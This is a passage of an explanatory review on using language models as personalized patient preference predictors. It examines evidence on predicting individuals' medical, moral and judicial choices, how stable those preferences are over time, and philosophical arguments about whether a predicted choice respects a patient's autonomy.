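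Most of these Facebook users were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model could get a low average error by assuming that everyone was. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 on openness without seeing any posts. Across the five traits, seeing the posts sometimes reduced errors, sometimes made no difference and sometimes increased them, and more text did not reliably help. The models were old or small, and the average user had written fewer than 900 words, so newer models with years of emails might do better. But the study shows that a model can have an acceptable average error and still fail to recognise the people who differ most from the norm.

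More recent models also make people look more alike than they are, but to a lesser degree. In the study by Park and colleagues, the model's answers varied only 70% as much as the participants' own when it was given demographics, and 87% as much when it was given interviews and surveys. Such a model will tend to miss unusual wishes, and the patients who hold them have the most to lose from a wrong prediction.

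Doctors could spot such patients if each prediction came with the probability that it is right. To be useful, these probabilities must be well calibrated and also distinguish between people. A model that gave every patient the average probability of refusing would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify anyone with unusual wishes.

Apart from the kidney study with synthetic patients, there is some evidence that models can estimate their own uncertainty. Park and colleagues cite a system that learned from people's everyday computer use and predicted their later behaviour with well-calibrated confidence. But predicting someone's next action on a computer is very different from predicting whether they would refuse dialysis. Until researchers check stated probabilities against real people's treatment choices, a doctor who reads that a patient is "80% likely" to refuse should not assume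 that four out of five such predictions are right.

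## Can models learn one person's moral and legal judgments?

Most questions in these survey tests ask about one attitude at a time. For example, *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) takes 253 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious values, and turns the answers of about 93,000 people into short statements of what each person values. A moral dilemma makes a person choose between such values. Someone may believe that doctors should save the young first and also that they should put parents first. Those beliefs alone don't show whether that person would give the only available kidney to a childless 25-year-old or to a 50-year-old with two children. To predict the choice, a model needs an estimate of how much each belief matters to that person. When the case is close, a small error in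 that estimate can reverse the prediction.

The details of a dilemma can also affect how closely a model matches people's judgments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added emotional details, personal relationships or extra consequences to moral dilemmas and compared 22 language models with people. Models that agreed with people about the plain version did not necessarily change their answers as people did when these details were added. A model could therefore match someone's stated principles and still mispredict what they would do in a particular case.

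People also find some dilemmas too hard to decide, and may change their answer when they see the same one again. A model that always chooses an option will misrepresent someone who would rather toss a coin than choose.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested whether language models could learn one person's answers to such dilemmas. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 132 people each decided 40 times which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many dependents they had. Each respondent saw a different, randomly generated set of pairs. In one version respondents had to choose a patient, and in the other they could also choose to flip a coin.

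The researchers showed eight language models 20 of a respondent's choices and asked them to predict the other 20 by answering as that person. For comparison, they fitted two conventional models to each respondent's first 20 choices: a decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a small neural network.

| Predictor | Accuracy when respondents had to choose | Accuracy when they could flip a coin |
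|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, no examples (average) | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| The same models, shown 20 choices (average) | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| Decision tree fitted to the 20 choices | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Neural network fitted to the 20 choices | 82.4% | 76.1% |

On average, the examples made almost no difference to the language models. The network's results show that the 20 choices did contain useful information.

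Only part of the network's lead came from data about the individual. In a separate test, the researchers pooled 30 choices from each respondent, fitted one model to all of them and predicted everyone's remaining ten. The best pooled model was right 77.6% of the time when respondents had to choose and 66.6% when they could flip a coin. The pooled and individual models were tested on different questions, so the comparison is rough, but personal data seem to have added about five percentage points in the first case and nine or ten in the second. The gain may be larger in the second case because people differ in their willingness to leave such a decision to chance.

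Without examples, the language models did much worse than the pooled model, partly because their priorities differed from most people's. In a related test, two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the patients' health or drinking habits, while people were more willing to trade one consideration against another. It may take more than 20 examples to get a model to stop following such a rigid rule.

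Fine-tuning worked better than showing examples in the prompt. Training Qwen-3-14B, a fairly small model, on the pooled choices raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 76.7%, close to that of the best pooled conventional model. This shows that a language model can learn how people in general make these choices, but the test didn't measure whether it can learn how one person makes them. The fine-tuned models were also poor at predicting when a respondent would flip a coin. More than 60% of the coin flips they predicted were in cases where the respondent had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the respondent had flipped a coin.

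### Would newer language models do better?

Nobody appears to have repeated the personalization test with models released in 2026. The newest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, also benefited most from the examples. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.2% when respondents had to choose, and from 47.2% to 54.3% when they could flip a coin. When the researchers checked nine models' own choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one whose preferred patient never changed when they reordered the questions, swapped the two patients or removed the earlier conversation.

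One model's gain doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that current models would fail in the same way. To match the network, they would still have to do much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 18 points behind it in the first version and 22 in the second.

Examples may also help more when they include the person's reasons. The kidney data contained only choices, so the models had to infer the reasons. In another experiment, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of AI answers and explained their preferences. Seeing some of an annotator's choices and explanations made a language model up to 9.9 percentage points better at predicting that annotator's other choices. Examples from a different annotator helped much less, so the model was learning something about the individual.

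GPT-4 did improve with examples in the kidney study by Cheng and colleagues, but those patients were synthetic and were choosing kidneys for themselves.

### How a fitted model works

The simplest kind of fitted model gives each patient a score. Suppose that for one respondent, each year of age subtracts 0.04 points, each daily drink subtracts 0.5 and each dependent adds 0.9. Patient A is 55, has two dependents and has one drink a day. Patient B is 32, has no dependents and doesn't drink. Compared with B, A gains 1.8 points for the dependents but loses 0.92 for being 23 years older and 0.5 for the drink, so A's score is 0.38 points higher.

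The logistic function, a standard formula, turns this lead into a probability. If the lead is *d*, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the lead grows. Here it is 59%. A second respondent might care less about dependents and give only 0.3 points for each. That would put A 0.82 points behind and lower the probability of choosing A to 31%. The model would then predict different choices for the two respondents, although they agree about which facts count in a patient's favour.

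A computer finds the weights by trial and error. If they all start at zero, every prediction is 50%, and the computer then adjusts them to make the respondent's actual choices more probable. For example, if the respondent keeps choosing patients with dependents over younger patients without them, the computer raises the weight on dependents. With only 20 choices, some patterns will be coincidences, so researchers usually penalise large weights. A neural network like the one in the kidney study is more flexible than a single weighted score. It can learn, for example, that dependents matter only when the patients are close in age.

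A simple way to allow for indecision is to predict a coin flip whenever the scores are close, say within half a point. The first respondent would then flip a coin between A and B. But people may be undecided because they think the patients are too similar, that both deserve the kidney, or that neither does. A rule based only on the score difference would miss someone who flips a coin because both patients have a strong claim.

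Many people use rules of thumb that a weighted score can't represent exactly. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is an interview study in which participants explained how they would allocate kidneys. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted the facts in each patient's favour and chose the patient with more.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn rules like these. They used data from two studies, in which 15 and 40 people judged pairs of kidney patients over ten days. On average, each person made over 300 usable choices. The researchers fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. The models were right 90% of the time in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for an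 ordinary weighted score.

In the more detailed model of one participant's choices, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted score included neither rule, but was right 76% of the time for this participant, compared with 78% for the detailed model. So a model can predict a person's choices well even if it leaves out rules the person uses.

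The 90% figure doesn't show how much these models learned about individuals, because Cousins and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a single model fitted to everyone. Some comparisons are also easy. Dickerson and colleagues found that more than 90% of people typically make the same choice when one patient is better in every respect.

People can correct what a fitted model has learned about them. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas. In one condition, participants read a plain-language description of what the model had inferred from a choice, and confirmed or removed each inference.

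But a model fitted to a person's answers covers only the features in the questions she was asked. A model of how the stroke patient would allocate kidneys would not show whether she would accept dialysis herself.

### Predicting judges' votes

Judges leave much better records than most patients do. US Supreme Court justices publish long opinions explaining their decisions, and lawyers read these opinions to guess how a justice will vote next.

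Researchers were predicting individual justices' votes well before modern language models. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the case and from all nine justices' past votes. The model used no information about the content of the case and was right 83% of the time.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so. Suppose half of all cases were unanimous and the other half split six to three. Predicting that each justice would vote with the majority of the other eight would be right for all nine justices in the first half and six of the nine in the second. That is also 83%, with no information about any particular justice. A lawyer preparing for a hearing couldn't use either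 method, because the other eight votes wouldn't have been cast yet.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test. They selected five recent majority opinions and five recent dissents by each of 11 justices, using only cases with one of each. Each of ten language models first read a justice's earlier opinions and rated them on 14 questions, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose. The average ratings formed the justice's profile. The model then received the profile, the facts of a new case and a yes-or-no legal question, but not the justice's name.

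| Information given to the model | Accuracy for the majority's author | Accuracy for the dissent's author | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile (average of ten models) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Profile (average of ten models) | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |
| Profile (Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model) | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |

The baseline is 50% by design, because the two authors in each case gave opposite answers and a model without a profile could not tell them apart. That model's answers matched the Court's actual decision 90.9% of the time, probably because it had memorized many of the rulings from its training data.

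The profiles helped the models, which lost 8 percentage points of accuracy on the majority authors but gained 31 on the dissenters. A useless profile might also have made the models doubt what they remembered, but they would then have lost as many correct answers about majority authors as they gained about dissenters. Even with the profiles, the models were on average wrong about most dissenters, whose votes they couldn't get right by remembering the outcome. Cases that the Court had not yet decided would be a better test.

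It is also unclear how specific each profile was to its justice. One of the 14 questions was close to asking whether the justice was conservative or liberal. Leaving it out reduced the average gain only from about 12 percentage points to 10, but the other answers may reveal much the same thing. A profile could improve predictions by identifying a justice's usual allies, without distinguishing the justice from them. Giving the models an ally's profile instead would test this, but Zheng and colleagues did not report doing so.

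Knowing the law well is not enough to predict judges either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored sympathy, as the law requires and as students in the same experiment had done. Sympathy did influence the federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions were therefore legally competent but a poor guide to how these judges decided, although the researchers hadn't asked it to imitate any of them.

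### Sounding like a person and judging like them

The network fitted to kidney choices predicts a person's decisions, though it can't write text. Language models can imitate how someone writes and still fail to predict what that person would conclude.

The best-known attempt to imitate a philosopher used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Researchers fine-tuned it on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then they asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick his real answer from the five. The experts were right 51% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts,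 while 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance.

These results are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they first seem. The experts' wrong guesses were divided among four machine answers, so they chose each one about 12% of the time on average. More importantly, the test measured whether an answer could pass for Dennett's, not whether it took his position. Readers might choose an answer that defended a view he rejected because it was written in his style, or pass over one that stated his view because the prose was flat. GPT-3 is also long out of date. A current model's answers would probably be harder to tell from Dennett's, but that wouldn't show that the model was better at predicting his views.

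The same distinction applies to judges. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) turned the decisions of individual Hebrew-language judges into training examples and fine-tuned a model for each judge. They report that the models' output was indistinguishable from human judges' reasoning. That is a considerable achievement with limited data, but two judges can write equally convincing opinions and reach opposite verdicts. Testing whether a model judges like a particular person requires comparing its verdicts with that person's in cases left out of its training data.

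This matters for a P4 trained on a patient's emails. If the model predicted that the stroke patient would refuse dialysis and explained why in her favourite phrases, her daughter might trust it because it sounded like her mother, even though the phrases would show only that the model had learned how her mother wrote. Developers could reduce this risk by stating the prediction in neutral language and reporting the model's measured accuracy on real treatment choices beside it.

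## How long does a prediction stay accurate as the person changes?

Suppose the stroke patient had answered a long questionnaire about medical treatment five years before her stroke, and a P4 built from her answers predicts that she would refuse dialysis. This prediction could be wrong for three reasons. Her answers may have contained noise, such as a misread question or a passing mood. Her views may have changed since then, which is called drift. Or the company that makes the language model may have replaced it with a version that gives a different answer from the same record.

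The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Asking more questions averages out noise, but it doesn't make old answers current. The length of the gap also depends on what the P4 is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict what she wanted when she was last autonomous, as Earp and colleagues propose, only changes before the stroke matter.

### How stable are treatment preferences?

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of these studies, however, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences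 at least once.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changed back, and they used the highest figure when a study reported several. They also included preferences about where to die. A patient who is asked more often has more chances to give a different answer. Among the 15 best studies, each additional interview raised the share of unstable patients by about 7 percentage points, while the length of the study made no difference.

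Murali and colleagues take this as a sign of how quickly preferences shift, but noise alone could produce the same pattern. If every patient had a settled preference but gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, 18% would appear to have changed after two interviews and 52% after seven, an increase of about 7 points per interview. If preferences drifted steadily, longer studies should find more change. Real but brief mood swings would also fit the pattern. Murali and colleagues mention a study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

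Individual studies give very different figures:

- Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used a long-running American survey. Of 5,646 older people who reported at least twice whether their living will asked to limit treatment, 700 (12%) reported a change at some point over eight years. Some others may have changed their minds without rewriting the document.
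- *Instability of willingness to accept life sustaining treatments* followed 265 Dutch outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease for one year. They were clinically stable, yet this is one of the ten studies in which more than half of the patients changed.
- *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about whether extending life was important to them, compared with at least 80% for each of five other goals, such as comfort and independence.

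The study of frail older people also shows that averages can hide changes in individuals. The share who considered it important to extend life was 43% at the start, 32% after 12 weeks and 39% after 24 weeks. A population predictor built at the start would still have been roughly right about the group at 24 weeks, although about four in ten people had changed their rating during that time.

Verbal summaries of this research can also mislead. Another review, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, says a 2022 study found considerable shifts in preferences. But according to Murali and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the patients in that study changed their goals over six years.

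### Who changes most?

The evidence is mixed on whether people change their minds when their health changes. Nine of the studies that Auriemma and colleagues reviewed tested for such a link, and they showed no consistent pattern. Murali and colleagues found that changes in preferences were linked to health, depression, hopelessness and misunderstandings about prognosis, but the direction varied. In one study, patients with poorer well-being became more likely to want to die in an institution, while in another, recently hospitalised patients became more likely to want to die at home. In a Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, 86% of patients kept the same preferences. Additional illness and the death of a relative affected preferences, but being in hospital and rating one's own health as poor did not.

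Auriemma and colleagues also found that seriously ill people had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illnesses, possibly because they have already had to think about treatment, while to healthy people the question still seems remote. This difference is a problem for a P4, because developers would collect much of its data while people were well.

People who had planned their care in advance also had more stable wishes. Planning may not be the cause, since people with settled views are probably more willing to write them down. In three randomised trials in the newer review, a planning programme made no significant difference to how often patients changed their wishes. So an advance directive may be a sign that a patient's wishes are stable, but persuading more people to write one wouldn't necessarily make their wishes more stable.

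Refusals of treatment generally lasted longer than requests for it in the studies that Auriemma and colleagues reviewed. If that holds for the stroke patient, an old refusal of dialysis is better evidence of current wishes than an old acceptance would be. A P4 could therefore reduce the weight of acceptances faster than that of refusals as they age.

### How often do people reverse their moral choices?

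Moral dilemmas are useful for studying noise because researchers can repeat them within days, before much has happened to the person. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers repeatedly presented six of the choices with the patients and their details in a different order.

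In the larger of two experiments, the 52 participants almost never changed their answer when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate. When the choice was controversial, 86% to 88% of answers matched the person's own most common answer. Only five people were perfectly consistent. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so the apparent rate of reversal depends on how researchers count it.

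Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Participants spent longer on answers that went against their usual choice. In one dilemma, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. They were also less consistent when a model fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work on whether to sacrifice some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment.

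### Telling change from noise

Noise should cause about as many reversals after an hour as after a year, while drift should cause more as time passes. Researchers can therefore estimate noise by repeating a question within one session, then estimate drift from how much more often people reverse their answers after a longer gap.

Researchers can also fit a model to each session and check whether the models make the same predictions. Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time. But a model fitted to one session's choices is imprecise, so they also simulated people who always followed a fixed rule. Two models of the same simulated person made the same prediction only 89% of the time. Imprecision could therefore explain more than half of the differences between models of real people, without any change of mind or noise in people's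 answers.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated dilemma 6% to 20% of the time. Models of the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests some real change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

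The researchers then sorted participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Some people gave inconsistent answers although their models hardly changed, so their inconsistency looks like noise. Another 153 people were unstable on both measures. Models fitted to their choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the most stable group, and in three of four tests the errors increased as participants answered more questions after the training data ended. The weights in their models also seemed to move further with each session, but this is less informative because the researchers' measure adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only rise, even if the changes are random.

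Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been working out what they cared about or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. An AI proxy should follow the later choices if the participants had thought harder about them, and the earlier ones if they were getting tired.

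### How much accuracy does drift cost?

The cost is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a model matched a person's old preference with probability *a*, and the preference has since flipped with probability *f*. The model is right now if it was right before and the preference hasn't flipped, or if it was wrong before and the preference has flipped. If flips are unrelated to the model's errors, its accuracy is now

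*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

With *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so a model that was 80% accurate has become no better than the average relative in the 2006 review. More accurate models have more to lose:

| Preferences that have flipped | Model that was 80% accurate | Model that was 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 62% |
| 20% | 68% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In practice, flips and errors are probably related. People who are nearly undecided are hard to predict and change their minds easily, so some flips will turn wrong predictions into right ones and accuracy will fall less than the formula implies. Accuracy could fall more than the formula implies if a severe illness overturned settled preferences that the model had predicted well.

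The share of people who answer differently on a retest is also a poor estimate of *f*, because some of those differences are noise. In a study of purchase decisions by Deng and colleagues, participants gave the same answer in two survey waves 85% of the time. If the other 15% had been real changes unrelated to the model's errors, the best method's accuracy should have fallen from 62% in the earlier wave to 59% in the later one, but it was 63%. We would expect this result if most of the changed answers were noise, though the test had only 30 participants.

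A proper test of drift would compare a digital twin's predictions with the person's answers to the same questions soon after the record was made and again years later. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses suitable data from a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. The researchers built each persona from answers given before 2023 and tested it on the person's answers from 2023 onwards. But a wrong prediction in such a test doesn't by itself show that the person changed, because the record may never have contained the relevant information.

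### When the model changes

Updating the language model can change a prediction even if the person and the record stay the same. So far, updates seem to have improved average accuracy. Park and colleagues gave 50 participants' interviews to a series of OpenAI models with the same instructions. Agreement with the participants' survey answers was five percentage points higher for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-4o. The version of GPT-4o now available scored 66%, close to the 67% GPT-4o scored for these participants in 2024.

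Two versions of a model can have the same average accuracy and still make different predictions for many individuals, though. If each were right about 70 of 100 patients and they had no errors in common, they would disagree about 60 patients. The stroke patient's daughter would have good reason to distrust a P4 that predicted refusal in March and acceptance in April, with no new information about her mother.

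Some of this disagreement would occur even without a model update. When Park and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on the interviews of 100 participants, it gave the same answer only 79% of the time, about as often as people repeated their own answers after two weeks. Developers should therefore run each version several times before attributing a changed prediction to an update.

Hospitals could keep using one fixed version of a model, as researchers often do to make their results reproducible. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they could do so indefinitely, but they would miss improvements in newer versions. Before switching, a hospital could test the new version on questions that each patient had already answered and show doctors any predictions that had changed.

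### Can developers keep the record current?

The simplest precaution is to date everything in the record. Relatives could then see whether a prediction is based on something the patient said last month or 12 years ago, though they couldn't tell from the date whether she had since changed her mind.

Developers could also give recent data more weight, but this helps only if the recent answers reflect real change. Keswani and colleagues point out that noisy answers instead call for training methods that don't overreact to a few inconsistent choices. Suppose 1,000 people have always refused dialysis, 5% of them have now changed their minds, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. In the next survey, 45 of the 50 who have changed would accept dialysis, but so would 95 of the 950 who haven't. Only about a third of the acceptances would reflect a real change of mind.

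Asking again would make it much easier to tell real changes from errors. If the survey were repeated a few days later and the errors were independent, about 41 of the people who had changed would accept dialysis a second time, compared with about 10 of the others. Roughly 80% of those who accepted twice would therefore have changed. A P4 should treat one surprising answer as a reason to ask again, if the person can still answer.

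HPCO's *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a summary of a review of 40 studies, reports that current evidence doesn't establish how often to review care plans, which parts to review or which patients to put first. A sensible schedule for asking people again might combine occasional reviews with extra ones after a new diagnosis, a hospital stay or the death of a relative. But frequent questions would be a burden and might change the views they are meant to measure.

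An expiry date would stop doctors from relying on a very old record. One way to set it is to estimate when the model would become less accurate than always predicting the most common choice. Suppose a P4 started at 80% accuracy and the most common choice is right 70% of the time. By the formula above, the P4 would no longer be more accurate once about 17% of preferences had flipped, assuming that equal numbers of people change in each direction. That could take more than eight years if patients resembled the Americans with living wills, but it might take less than one if they resembled the Dutch outpatients, although some of those outpatients' changes were probably noise or temporary. A single expiry date for everyone would therefore be arbitrary, and it would discard old refusals that were still accurate.

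None of these remedies deals well with an illness that changes what a person values. Murali and colleagues describe projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their present preferences will last even if their health or mood changes. A healthy woman may sincerely say she could never live with dialysis, then find after a year of kidney disease that she can. Researchers can update her record with new answers as long as she can communicate, but not if a sudden stroke leaves her unable to. A model could learn from other patients how preferences usually change after a stroke, but it would then be using a population predictor to adjust her record. Whether her earlier or present wishes should prevail is a separate ethical question.

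### Is a P4 more current than a directive or a relative?

Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could draw on more recent information than other methods. This is plausible if the patient keeps answering questions about treatment. But a P4 built from a single questionnaire goes out of date just as a directive does, and its age may be harder to notice because a directive normally carries a date.

New emails and posts arrive continuously, but most don't mention treatment. Fine-tuning a P4 on all of them could even make it less current, because years of writing that reflects old opinions can outnumber the few texts that reflect a recent change of mind, as in Marchegiani's example of Alice and her church. Recent data don't guarantee accuracy either. The agent in the Singapore study often missed changes of mind even though its information was only minutes old.

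Relatives' knowledge can go out of date too, and the studies of discussion give little reason to think that talking to the patient reliably fixes this. But a daughter who visits every week may notice that her mother has become more afraid of dying or more tired of hospitals, even if her mother never writes it down. No study described here has compared a P4, a directive and a relative on the same patients after a gap of several years, so the claim that a P4 stays more current is untested.

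## Is a correctly predicted choice the person's own?

Suppose a P4 had none of the weaknesses described so far and correctly predicted that the stroke patient would refuse dialysis. Her doctors would then do what she would have told them to do, but without her having made the choice. Some bioethicists think this difference matters a great deal, because they understand autonomy as making one's own choices, which is more than getting what one would have chosen.

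Their claim is strongest when the patient can still decide. Doctors might operate on a man who needs surgery without asking him, because a model that has never been wrong about him predicts that he would agree. Even if he would have agreed and is pleased with the result, most people would still say that the doctors wronged him. He would have received the right treatment but lost authorship, meaning his standing as the one who makes the choice. A more accurate model would not have prevented this, because the prediction was already correct.

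In *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, Funer and Hempeler make a similar point about advance directives. They draw on the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock, who wrote that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Even very accurate predictions, Funer and Hempeler write, "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship". When a man leaves his house to his niece in a will, the will gives her the house as well as showing that he wanted her to have it. If he had left no will, she couldn't claim the house by producing an accurate model of him. Similarly, a patient who signs a directive makes a decision, while a prediction only tells other people what she would probably have decided.

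They also consider a directive better evidence than a prediction, because the patient actually formed and expressed the preference. But a vague directive from 15 years ago could be a worse guide than a good model given the patient's answers from last month. The argument about authorship doesn't depend on which is more accurate, though, so defenders of the P4 can't answer it by improving their models.

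### Annoni's argument

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, uses this idea to reject a common defence of the P4. He argues that a surrogate who relies on a P4 cannot meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, and that respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the right treatment. The P4's proposers agree with the second claim, so the dispute is about whether an incapacitated patient's autonomy can be respected at all.

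*Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs Annoni's reasoning. If doctors respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by choosing what fits her values, the same should be true of a patient who is awake. A doctor could then secretly give the awake patient a placebo, reasonably assuming he would prefer it, and claim to be respecting his autonomy. Since that is unacceptable, Annoni concludes that respect for autonomy requires "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent".

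Earp and colleagues reply that the placebo case is different. A competent patient's current choices take priority, and deceiving him undermines them however well the treatment fits his values. An unconscious patient has no current choice to undermine, so her doctors should look for other expressions of her autonomy, first in any advance directive and then in her general values. This answers the placebo case, because the stroke patient lost her ability to decide to the stroke and not to her doctors. But the reply shows only that acting on a prediction needn't violate her autonomy, and Annoni could accept that while still denying that it respects her autonomy.

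Earp and colleagues also argue that Annoni's standard would rule out many accepted practices. Advance directives can't specify every situation, people who donate tissue to a biobank agree to research not yet planned, and doctors renew prescriptions without a new discussion each time. These examples show that consent needn't be specific or recent, but in each the person agreed to something, which isn't true of a P4 built without the patient's permission. Their remaining example, emergency treatment of unconscious patients, is closer to the P4, but doctors can justify it by the patient's interests without appealing to autonomy.

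Their own view is that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. Following a competent patient's decision respects it most. When that is impossible, following the values she held when she was last autonomous respects it more than relying only on other people's judgment of her interests. They call this respect for her *former* autonomy, and say they are not claiming that an unconscious patient has any autonomy left.

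The two sides partly agree. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), a summary of his argument, Annoni accepts that a P4 could honour a patient's unique identity and ease the burden on surrogates. Earp and colleagues agree that it could do both. In *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement* (2025), Annoni replied to his commentators, partly to correct what he saw as misunderstandings.

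The disagreement would matter most when a prediction conflicts with the family's wishes or the doctors' judgment. If the P4's prediction counted as the stroke patient's own decision, her doctors would have to follow it even if her daughter objected and they thought dialysis would be good for her. If it is a way of honouring who she was, they should give it weight but could still be persuaded otherwise. Annoni is right to resist the first interpretation. The patient made no decision, so calling a prediction her decision gives it unwarranted authority.

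### Is a surrogate's guess any better?

If an AI's prediction can't be the patient's own choice because she didn't make it, then neither can her daughter's guess. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, whose attitudes to AI predictions varied widely. It suggests that the doctors may have had different ideas of autonomy in mind. One is sovereignty, which means learning the facts, weighing the options and deciding. Neither a P4 nor a surrogate can help an unconscious patient do any of this. Another is authenticity, which means that decisions fit the patient's preferences. A P4 could help with that if it predicts well.

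This rejoinder is convincing for relatives who become surrogates by default, but less so for surrogates whom the patient appointed. If the stroke patient had signed a document naming her daughter to decide for her, the daughter's decision would carry the patient's authority, even if it rested on a bad guess. A P4 that the patient never asked for would have no such authority. But this difference depends on whether the patient authorised the surrogate, and it doesn't show that she could authorise only a human being.

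Starke and Jox see another advantage in human surrogates. As Earp and colleagues describe their view, respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding and applying her personal reasoning, which takes long experience of her as a person. Earp and colleagues reply, as defenders of population predictors do, that knowing whether a patient would want a treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that surrogates' low accuracy suggests that few of them understand the patient's reasoning this well.

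That is a fair answer if the only aim is to identify the right treatment. But in 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether it matters more which decisions get made or who makes them, and studies of accuracy can't answer that question. Some patients care more about having their family decide than about which treatment they get. Following a daughter's mistaken guess may be closer to what such a patient wanted than following a model's correct prediction.

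### Preferences that form while deciding

Another objection is that a prediction treats preferences as if they already existed, when people often work out what they want by having to choose. Daus argues in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy* that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people identify which of their preferences matter most. Drawing on existentialist philosophy, Daus argues that contemplating and experiencing death encourages people to do this by reminding them that their lives are finite. On this view, a P4 could diminish the autonomy of both patients and surrogates by letting them leave this task to a machine.

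The stroke patient may never have thought about dialysis. If she had been able to discuss it, she might have asked what her days would be like, heard how her daughter felt and formed a view. A P4 would have to predict how that conversation would have ended, and it might have ended differently with a different doctor. If so, there may be no fact about what she would have chosen. Survey participants who have no settled view and answer differently each time present the same difficulty.

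But a P4 wouldn't deprive her of the chance to deliberate, because the stroke has already done that. Daus's argument applies better to healthy people, who might put off thinking about death if they expected a model to handle it. It also applies to surrogates, although they may have good reasons to want help. Research cited by Funer and Hempeler found that deciding for a patient often leaves them with stress, guilt and doubt. Whether a P4 would make either group think less is an empirical question.

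The objection does support the original proposal's suggestion that a P4 should estimate how certain the patient is about her preferences. If the record suggests that she had no settled view about dialysis, her doctors need to know that. An answer of only "refuse" would present the model's best guess as a decision she had made.

### Should a model predict her choice or her values?

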